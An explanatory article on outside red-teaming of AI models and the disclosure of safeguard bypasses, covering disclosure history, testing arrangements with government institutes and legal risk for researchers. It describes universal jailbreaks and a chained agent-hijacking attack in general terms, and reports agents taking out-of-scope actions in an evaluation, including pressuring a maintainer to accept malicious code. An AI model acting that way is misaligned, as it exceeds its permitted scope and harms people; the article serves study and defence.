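# External red-teaming across AI platforms and the disclosure of safeguard bypasses

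## What a safeguard bypass is, and how software flaws are disclosed

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of using an AI model that gets past the measures its developer relies on to stop it from giving harmful help. The companies that deploy large models search for bypasses, as do many people outside those companies, including academics, security firms, government institutes, and hobbyists. This work is called red-teaming, a term borrowed from computer security, where a red team imitates an attacker, with the owner's permission and under agreed rules, to help the system's defenders. In AI, the term also covers uninvited searches for weaknesses.

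An outsider who finds a bypass has to decide whom to tell, how long to keep quiet and how much to publish. People who find flaws in ordinary software have faced the same decisions for decades and have settled on a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the affected companies first and the public later, on an agreed or announced schedule. Proposals for AI mostly borrow from that routine, although it suits bypasses poorly in several respects.

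### Safeguards, bypasses and transfer

Most public chatbots have several kinds of safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and usually adds filters, which are smaller programs, often models themselves, that check the user's message before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. Staff or automated systems also monitor usage for signs of abuse and can close accounts, though this works more slowly. Access limits determine who can use the model or its riskiest abilities.

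Whether a safeguard has failed depends on which layer one looks at. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) describe a language model that can produce hate speech, paired with a second model that detects and blocks it. They argue that the language model's documentation should admit the problem, while the whole system's documentation can promise that such text never reaches the user. On that view, getting hate speech out of the first model shows nothing new unless the text also gets past the detector. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), and proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, keeps its refusal training when copied but loses the developer's monitoring and account controls, which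 stay on the developer's servers.

Some bypasses work for a single question. A universal bypass is one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, though the threshold for "most" varies between studies. A harmful project usually takes many questions, so a person with a narrow bypass has to start again at each refusal. A bypass transfers if it also works on models other than the one the tester found it on, including other companies' models. A universal bypass can fail on every other model, and one that transfers widely can still cover only a narrow sort of request. Researchers don't all use these terms the same way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a flaw "universal" when it affects many general-purpose systems at once, which is transfer in the sense used here.

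### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

Longpre and colleagues, who built a reporting tool for AI, also defined four terms that people in the field tend to use loosely. The table gives shortened versions of their definitions and what each term would mean for a bypass.

| Term | Definition | Applied to a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The method works, whether or not anyone has misused it |
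| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a security professional's word | The same weakness, seen as an opening for an attacker |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a safety engineer's word | The same weakness, seen as a source of accidents or harm |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations | Someone uses the method and gets forbidden help |

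"Vulnerability" and "hazard" have identical definitions and differ only in who uses the term. The boundary of "incident" is less clear than it seems, because a policy violation is enough to qualify. A tester who extracts a forbidden answer from a live product has arguably caused an incident, even if they immediately store the answer in a locked file.

"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that handles software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a security policy. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in the same way, but include policies beyond security.

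The standard public catalogue of software flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), run by the non-profit MITRE. Its definition of a vulnerability requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has not leaked secrets, corrupted data or gone offline, so it meets the definition only if "integrity" is stretched to cover the case. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) used a thought experiment to explore what would follow if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. A year later CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that machine-learning vulnerabilities are often fundamentally different from software ones.

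Cattell and colleagues responded to this complaint with an early proposal for a wider notion, the flaw, which they define as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The existing record was thin and inconsistent. By their count, the CVE catalogue held two entries for machine-learning systems, and one of those, against an email filter from Proofpoint, was hard to judge in security terms. When Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT/CC issued a public note in 2019, but the finding never got a CVE number. That case is probably the closest the older record comes to a jailbreak.

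### Coordinated disclosure in software

Disclosure starts with a finder, who discovers the vulnerability and usually reports it. The report goes to the vendor, the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator, a third party that passes it on. CERT/CC lists these reasons for involving a coordinator: an inexperienced reporter, a large number of vendors, a dispute, or a threat to major infrastructure. The vendor checks whether the problem is real, ranks it against its other work, and then develops and tests a fix.

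During this time, called the embargo, everyone involved keeps the vulnerability secret from the public. When the embargo ends, the finder, vendor or coordinator publishes an advisory describing the vulnerability and its remedy, and the organisations that run the product install the fix. When CERT/CC coordinates, it typically plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt to reach the vendor. A leak can end the embargo early, and becomes more likely with every added party and every added week. CERT/CC also treats active exploitation, or a vendor that doesn't answer or denies the problem, as grounds for publishing early.

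In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw usually told the vendor privately and waited, according to Schneier's *Full Disclosure* (2001). In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the internet. The Computer Emergency Response Team, from which CERT/CC takes its name, dates from November 14 of that year, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA (1988), the American defence research agency behind it, announced that the team would respond to emergencies and serve as a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities, since no single organisation could keep experts on every kind of machine.

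The team became a clearinghouse to which researchers sent their findings. It verified them, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix existed. The weakness was that a vendor could avoid publication by never producing a fix. Schneier describes vendors that threatened researchers, and flaws that went unfixed for years.

People impatient with this process turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993. Its members practised full disclosure, which meant publishing the details of a vulnerability for everyone to see. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, defended the practice, though he was hardly neutral, as a founder of the website that hosted the list. He argued mainly that an honest person who finds a vulnerability may well not be the first to find it. Attackers often know about a vulnerability for months before the vendor does, and attack code tends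 to surface anyway while the vendor works on a patch. CERT also had defenders on the list. Vixie (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, thought it a good service to tell vendors before a vulnerability was widely known, although in his own description of a typical case, attackers find the vulnerability first and more of them learn of it from CERT's announcement.

Opponents of publishing vulnerabilities also had evidence. In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs, all written after researchers had demonstrated the flaws they exploited. Schneier explained the disagreement with a graph of the danger from a vulnerability over time, from its discovery until most users have patched. He calls the area under the curve the window of exposure, and both sides want it to be small. Secrecy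 keeps the danger low while few people know about the flaw, whereas publication raises it sharply but gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw soon. Which approach produces the smaller area depends on how quickly vendors act without pressure. Schneier thought they did little to fix flaws while secrecy was the norm and began to fix them quickly once full disclosure replaced it.

The compromise that emerged gave vendors notice before publication, but with a deadline. Rauch noted that many people on Bugtraq already told vendors first. Schneier wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice and then keep to the publication date, and he agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible. CERT/CC also moved towards this compromise. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that from October 9, 2000, CERT/CC would publish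 vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, with or without a patch. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold code that showed how to exploit them.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has that rule in nearly the same words. The period can be shorter when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and longer when the fix requires changing a standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC defends the deadline with an argument from the old dispute, that if no one publishes flaws responsibly, researchers feel they have no choice but to publish on their own to make the vendor act.

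CERT/CC has since extended the work to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that CERT/CC's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, began creating an AI security response team in the summer of 2023. That team and CERT/CC now also review reports submitted through FLARE-AI, the tool from Longpre and colleagues, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

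### Where a bypass departs from a software bug

The routine depends on the vendor being able to follow the finder's steps and see the same failure. With a language model, the vendor often can't, because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a method succeeds on 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A vendor who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure (0.95 to the tenth power) and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. An attacker who tries the same method a hundred times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

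Cattell and colleagues argue that a report of a model flaw has to meet a statistical standard, because models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states and everyone expects them to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report that one unwanted email got through is nearly useless, and a thousand such emails might not change much, but an easy procedure for getting any email through is worth having. Some outputs are so bad that a single occurrence is enough. The number of trials a report needs therefore depends on the harm, and no general rule can set it in advance. Developers of hosted models also update them without showing users a version number, and after an update nobody outside can rerun the original test on the same model.

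A programmer can often close a software hole with a small change to the code, but fixing a model may require retraining, a different architecture or a narrower statement of what the product is for. Sinha and colleagues call many AI vulnerabilities unpatchable. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered so that an image classifier misreads them, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. A developer can block the wording in a report and still be vulnerable to the next variant. Cattell and colleagues warn that a flaw absent from one version may return in a later one, so they want vendors to keep the evidence and retest periodically.

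Software has a few cases like this. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers patch the exploits they know and add further layers of defence. For AI, Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an attack method as a class and each specific use of it as a separate vulnerability, and they expect longer embargoes. The history above gives some reason for unease about longer embargoes, since vendors neglected flaws when disclosure could wait indefinitely. But even Schneier opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems when nobody could easily fix them and an attack would do serious harm. A universal bypass for biological weapons on a widely used model comes close to that description. Developers of hosted models have one advantage,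 because they can change the system for every user at once without waiting for thousands of administrators to install a patch. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage, because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

The evidence for a bypass can itself be harmful or illegal. Schneier held that vendors take a report of a software flaw seriously only when it includes working demonstration code, and that such code is also the only way to check the patch. The equivalent for a bypass is the method together with the answers it produced. If the test was about weapons, those answers may be dangerous even without the method. In some cases, possessing the answers is an offence. Child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that a report could inadvertently spread illegal sexual material involving children, and the sender may be liable regardless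 of intent.

A deeper difficulty is that somebody has to decide what the model should refuse. No vendor disputes that a stranger shouldn't be able to read other customers' email, but companies make different choices about whether a model should discuss the chemistry of explosives, and in how much detail. Cattell and colleagues build their framework around this. The developer publishes a card for the whole system that states its intent and scope, and a flaw is a departure from the card, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one product and not in another. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which came with extensive documentation, with a base model from the French company Mistral that other firms were supposed to build on, whose card was too sparse to support the process.

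The contrast also shows a weakness in the scheme, because a developer that promises little has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues propose two remedies. An independent panel would hear appeals when a vendor rejects a report, and could see confidential data that the vendor won't show the reporter. A purpose would also come into scope once enough people used the model for it, whether or not the card mentioned it. The definition from Longpre and colleagues is harder for a developer to avoid because it includes *implicit* policies, though someone must then say what those policies were.

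Opinions differ on whether AI needs new institutions for disclosing flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), announcing a paper by 34 authors, asked developers to invest in reporting and coordination designed for AI. Sinha and colleagues oppose separate disclosure centres for AI because attackers take the weakest route into a system, whether that is through the model or the ordinary code around it. Several of them work at the institute that houses CERT/CC, so they have a stake in the answer, but their argument is fair for products that contain a lot of conventional software around a model. It is weaker when the only failure is that the model answered a request it should have refused.

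A bypass may also affect several companies at once, as some software flaws have. In October 2001 a group at the University of Oulu in Finland found weaknesses in the handling of ASN.1, a data format that many network products shared, and held back publication because the problem was so large. CERT took on the coordination and attributed the delay in the announcement to the number of vendors, according to Schneier's newsletter, Crypto-Gram. Because the products shared a format, people knew where to look. Two companies that trained their models separately may have no component in common, in which case the way to learn whether a bypass transfers is to try it on each. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute told Carnegie Mellon University that a person who reports a flaw in one system generally isn't looking across all the other vendors. Longpre and colleagues found that the recipients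 of reports do not pass them on by default, which leaves the finder to notify every affected company alone.

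## Who tests from outside, and with what access

How much a finder can report depends on how much of the system they could see. Someone using a public chatbot sees a refusal, or an answer that stops halfway, and has to guess which safeguard caused it. A government tester working on the same model may be able to see the filter's decision on each message and switch the filter off. Outside testing comes in five main arrangements, which differ in access, who picks the targets, and who controls the results. The table shows the usual pattern, though contracts and contest rules vary.

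| Arrangement | What the tester can see and change | Who chooses the targets | Who owns the findings | What the tester may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated researcher | The public product; only their own inputs and settings | The researcher | The researcher, within the product's terms of use | Which safeguard failed, and anything not yet released |
| Open competition | Whatever models and tools the organiser provides | The organiser and its sponsors | Depends on the contest rules | Harms for which nobody wrote a task |
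| Contracted red team | Versions before release, sometimes with live data from the filters | The developer | Usually the developer, under the contract | Anything outside the brief, including other companies' models |
| Government institute | Prototypes, models without safeguards, internal policies | The institute and the developer, by negotiation | Depends on their agreement | Late changes, and risks outside its remit |
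| Developers testing each other | Each other's public models, with some filters relaxed | The company doing the testing | Each company, after an exchange of results | Weaknesses of the finished product |

### The public product, the competition and the contract

Most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Testers with only this access see little of the safeguards at work in a system like OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a family of three models from July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's account of the models' risks and tests, describes several layers of safeguards. A fast classifier flags messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower language model, which can block the answer. In two of the three models, further classifiers analyze the model's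 internal activity as it writes and can pause the text for a check.

A researcher who sees only the model's answers can't tell these layers apart. If a harmful answer gets through, the fast classifier may have missed the topic, or the monitor may have checked the answer and classified it as harmless. The developer would fix those two failures differently.

Unaffiliated researchers also risk losing their accounts, because a useful report takes repeated attempts, and OpenAI reviews accounts that keep seeking prohibited help and can restrict or ban them. To the company, a careful researcher looks much like an attacker. But unaffiliated researchers test the product the public uses, with every safeguard layer on, and can try the same method on several companies' products. A red team under contract to one developer is less likely to notice that a bypass also works elsewhere.

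In an open competition, an organiser offers prizes for breaking one or more models. Many people attack the same target in different ways, and the results can also serve as a benchmark. However, the organiser decides what counts as a success, and the prizes favour attacks that work quickly. Bounty programmes attract similar participants. Anthropic values them for the number and variety of reports they bring in, and looks to specialist teams for complex, subtle weaknesses (*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Some of these channels restrict who can take part. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's announcement of a "public" bounty for universal bypasses that admitted researchers by invitation and application.

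For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used four private red-teaming organisations, which its account doesn't name. They had access from June 3, 2026, and tested for more than a month. Their interface behaved like the product, but they could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels as they attacked. OpenAI asked them to find universal bypasses. To qualify, an attack had to produce forbidden output on "multiple examples" in cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI used this loose threshold only for initial screening, before trying the attacks on longer cybersecurity tasks.

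OpenAI states that it mitigated all the findings from these four teams before launch. It doesn't say how many there were or how severe they were, so an outsider can't judge how much the statement covers. The company likes to work with the same testers over many launches because they already know its policies and don't have to start over each time. That is a sensible reason, but the prospect of losing a long-standing client also gives a testing firm a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI.

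The industry's own description of outside testing leaves it to the developer to initiate. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out practices among the forum's member companies, outside assessments can help confirm a developer's safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement the developer's expertise. The forum recommends them "where appropriate".

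### The government institutes in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models under voluntary agreements with the companies. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. In 2024, NIST announced that CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and planned to give both companies feedback on safety improvements. In September 2025, both companies published accounts of how the two bodies had used their access.

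OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two different jobs. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

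CAISI at first thought that the product's other defences made both vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the whole chain worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. The fix was probably this fast partly because the chain included ordinary software vulnerabilities, so it is weak evidence of how fast a company can repair a safeguard that a user has talked the model past.

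AISI worked on that second kind of problem, looking from May 2025 for universal bypasses of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic let both institutes attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and stop bypasses, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The access the companies describe went far beyond what customers get.

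| Non-public access | OpenAI, to AISI | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before launch | Prototypes of the safeguard systems | Several early versions of the classifiers |
| Models with less protection | Variants with certain guardrails removed | A range from fully unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents | Policy guidance on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, detailed content policy |
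| Live data from safeguards | The reasoning of the safety monitors | Classifier scores |
| Control over the set-up | Selected safeguards and account bans switched off, custom configurations | Multiple system configurations |

AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers. A test of the model alone would have missed one group of weaknesses, which were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI does not say how long it took to fix any of the biological findings.

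OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal bypass of the full moderation system now took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts triggered many moderation flags, which would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

The institutes found a range of weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment, including several universal bypasses. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, not only the specific example. The company and the testers were in daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic did not publish the number of weaknesses or any repair times, so the one business day in CAISI's case is the only repair time in either company's account.

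The institutes added little to the companies' accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does much the same. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for the dozen reports and the one-day repair.

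The AI Security Institute (AISI) has extended this work to other companies. It announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and another with Microsoft, which includes safeguard testing, in May 2026. Because it works with several companies, AISI is unusually well placed to find out whether a bypass of one company's safeguards also works on another's, if its agreements permit such tests.

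### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2026 the institute turned to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* lists outside tests of that model's cyber capabilities by AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI then tested the safeguards and in six hours found a universal bypass, meaning one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterward, but AISI could not verify that the final version worked.

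AISI tested GPT-5.6, whose most capable model is called Sol, in several rounds. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' labels. In every round up to the launch, it found universal bypasses in cybersecurity, often within hours. Some kept working through long autonomous tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cybersecurity, which makes them more worrying because a bypass that makes the model less capable is less useful to an attacker.

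Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific bypasses that AISI reported. It also passed on AISI's expectation that further red-teaming would find similar ones. OpenAI's account of this work is more candid than its account of its four private teams.

OpenAI had already run its own automated search for bypasses, using more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours. It judged the results by the share of tasks an attacker could complete on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the safeguards running. The best universal bypass it found allowed 10.0% at first and 0% after further mitigations. The 0% result applies only to that bypass, and AISI kept finding others.

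OpenAI accepts that universal bypasses probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" to discover one. AISI found bypasses in hours, so the safeguards seem to fall short of that aim, even allowing for AISI's expertise and inside view of them. OpenAI plans to continue testing while people use the model, and has a rapid response team for new findings.

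### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A competitor knows more about building safeguards than almost any other outsider. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on August 27. The exercise was mainly about alignment (what the models are inclined to do), but parts of it covered misuse and bypasses.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An agent built on a Claude model invented situations and played the user. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 graded these conversations, in nearly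 all cases without being shown which model it was grading.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied with clearly harmful requests when developer-level instructions encouraged it, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

In the other direction, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models resisted bypasses less well than o3 and o4-mini in its tests, though in one scenario they matched o3 after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI also found Claude slightly better than o3 at following the developer's instructions when the user pushed against them. Anthropic rated o3 and o4-mini as aligned as its own models or better overall.

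The design limits what the results can show about safeguards. Both companies tested through the public developer interface, which can lack filters and instructions found in the consumer products, and each relaxed some of its filters so that the other's tests could run. The results therefore describe the models' training more than the finished products. Anthropic couldn't use tests that need access to a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work well with that model. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

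In one test, OpenAI replayed on the Claude models the exact conversations that human red-teamers had used to get particular OpenAI models to depart from the developer's instructions. Such a replay shows whether one company's known weaknesses carry over to another company's models, but it can't reveal weaknesses that only the other company's models have. OpenAI had expected the Claude models to do well for this reason, and they did.

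The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. OpenAI wrote about making "future iterations" easier with shared tools and standards, but there is little sign that mutual testing has become routine. In a review of GPT-5.5, thezvi still wished that OpenAI, Anthropic and ideally Google would run all of one another's tests. The section headings of the GPT-5.6 card list AISI and Apollo Research, a specialist testing organisation, as external evaluators, but no rival developer.

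### Whether deeper access finds more, and what it costs

Both companies say that testers find more problems when they can see more of the system. Anthropic bases this on its experience with the two institutes, and OpenAI says AISI's access exposed failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. This makes sense, because a tester can tell from a classifier's score, but not from a refusal alone, how close an attempt came to succeeding.

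Nobody has compared equally skilled teams with different levels of access, which would settle the matter. AISI also brought expertise and months of time to the 2025 work and didn't have to worry about account bans, so access alone doesn't explain its results. The GPT-5.6 tests come closest to a comparison, but the four private teams saw much the same safeguard data as AISI, and OpenAI published no figures for those teams' findings. The claim is better supported on timing. Outsiders with no special access can't test prototypes, and AISI's work on them let OpenAI strengthen its safeguards before public release.

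Deeper access also makes it harder to judge real-world danger from the results. If an expert who can see the monitor's reasoning needs a few hours, a criminal who can't will probably need longer and may lose several accounts. AISI's times for GPT-5.6 are useful for comparing one round of safeguards with the next, but they don't measure what an ordinary attacker would have to do.

Testing a model with its safeguards off can be hazardous. IT Brief UK reported on a routine cyber evaluation in which AISI gave models internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs it reviewed, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and pressured a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of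 real-world harm.

External testers may lack independence because the developer controls their access and can attach conditions to it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what comes out. The 2025 work fits this description fairly well, since nearly everything reported about it came from the companies.

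The AI Security Institute's record in 2026 gives more reason for confidence. The public learned that the institute had been unable to verify OpenAI's final repair to GPT-5.5, and that it expected more bypasses of GPT-5.6. In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Close cooperation evidently hasn't stopped it from publishing unwelcome results. A government institute can probably publish such results more easily than a private firm that needs the next contract. But a company that dislikes them could still decline to renew a voluntary agreement.

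Evaluators have begun to write down minimum terms for such work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that deals with independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that carry out such assessments, propose detailed conditions of independence for a stricter form of scrutiny, the audit:

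- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the company.
- Standard terms of engagement keep companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.
- People who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period.
- Auditors can choose their own measures and widen the scope when something unexpected turns up.
- The company can correct factual errors but has no undue influence over the conclusions.

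They don't accept that access and independence conflict. Auditors at the lower end of their four assurance levels rely heavily on information from the company, so a tester with little access depends on the company's honesty even if the company doesn't pay them. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but they consider that level infeasible for now. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. This is a fair answer to the view that testers stay independent by keeping their distance from the company, though it doesn't address who pays the testers.

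Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. An assessor would then depend less on any single client, but the industry would still fund its work. Developers also help write the rules. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which is to turn international standards into practical specifications for assessments. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, has complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Outside testers can take over the grading, but her complaint about who writes the tests would still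 apply if developers dominated the bodies that set the standards.

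## The legal risks of testing and reporting

A red team under contract has the developer's permission to attack a model, but a researcher working alone on the public product rarely does. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that merely probing for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported a bypass as an independent researcher, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests many developers' models before release.

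A researcher who breaks a platform's usage policies can lose their account. In theory, they can also be sued under copyright or computer-misuse law, or prosecuted. Most of the cases researchers have documented are lost accounts, but fear of lawsuits or prosecution may still keep people from testing or from reporting what they find.

### Lost accounts

Two early cases appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), an official review of whether copyright law hinders AI research. In one, Masterkey, a study of jailbreaks on commercial chatbots, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment. Ernie was built mainly for Chinese, and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. Masterkey included only a small test on Ernie, but reported no trouble attacking OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

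The other case involved the image generator Midjourney. After a co-author of an article on visual plagiarism reported his first results, Midjourney banned him twice. It also added a warning to its terms that users who try to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees.

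*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and other academics, put the cost of such suspensions at hundreds of dollars and criticized companies for also blocking banned users' credit cards and email addresses. The Copyright Office wasn't persuaded, because the paper neither documented the costs nor compared them with a normal research budget.

When a tester loses an account partway through testing, the interrupted work is probably a bigger loss than the money. The tester can't finish measuring how often a bypass works or check later whether the developer's fix holds. The older cases may also understate the current risk, since OpenAI now reviews the accounts of users who repeatedly seek prohibited help.

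### The copyright decision of 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, prohibits bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, and a safeguard at first appears to be an access control, so AI researchers worried that the law might cover jailbreaks. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, says companies have often used the DMCA to retaliate against security researchers (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*).

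Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security research already had an exemption, and in the round that ended in 2024 researchers asked for another to cover tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy, including tests for bias and other harmful output. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which lobbies for legal protection of such work, argued to the Office that the many signatories of an open letter on the subject showed how widely the law was deterring research.

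The Librarian refused the exemption in a final rule published in the Federal Register on October 28, 2024. But the reasoning mostly favored testers, because the Register of Copyrights concluded that section 1201 probably doesn't apply to what they do.

The Register reasons that an access control requires the user to supply something, such as a password or a key, before getting in. She found that none of the safeguards she examined, which were filters, hidden instructions to the model and refusal training, works this way. Almost any prompt gets through, and the boundary between permitted and forbidden prompts is blurred. In one study that the Office cites, OpenAI's filters failed on 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody was attacking them.

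The Register added that a jailbreak prompt probably wouldn't count as circumvention even if safeguards were access controls, because the system processes it like any other prompt and nothing is removed or switched off. Any consequences for the user come from the company's reading of its own terms of service. She reached similar conclusions about people who open new accounts with valid credentials after a ban and people who work around request limits. Retraining a model on new data probably falls outside the law too, partly because harmless retraining can weaken refusals by accident.

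The Register also wanted evidence that section 1201 itself was holding researchers back. Baidu and Midjourney had closed accounts, but neither had invoked the DMCA, and nobody described abandoning a project for fear of it. She also worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that similar research not covered by it was illegal. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and stressed that the refusal was not a judgment on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

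The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a part of the Commerce Department that the Register has to consult, supported the exemption. Many products give the model a system prompt, hidden instructions that the developer trains it not to reveal. NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract these instructions would be circumvention, but it agreed with the Register on the other activities. The distinction makes some sense, since a system prompt may well be the company's copyrighted work, while an answer about poisons is not obviously anyone's. A tester who wants to minimize the risk of violating section 1201 therefore has more reason to be careful with hidden instructions than with dangerous answers.

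NTIA also accepted academics' statements that the law had deterred them, while the Register wanted examples. Research that nobody starts leaves little trace, so a lack of examples doesn't prove that the law deterred no one. Still, the supporters didn't describe a single abandoned study, even anonymously, in several rounds of comments.

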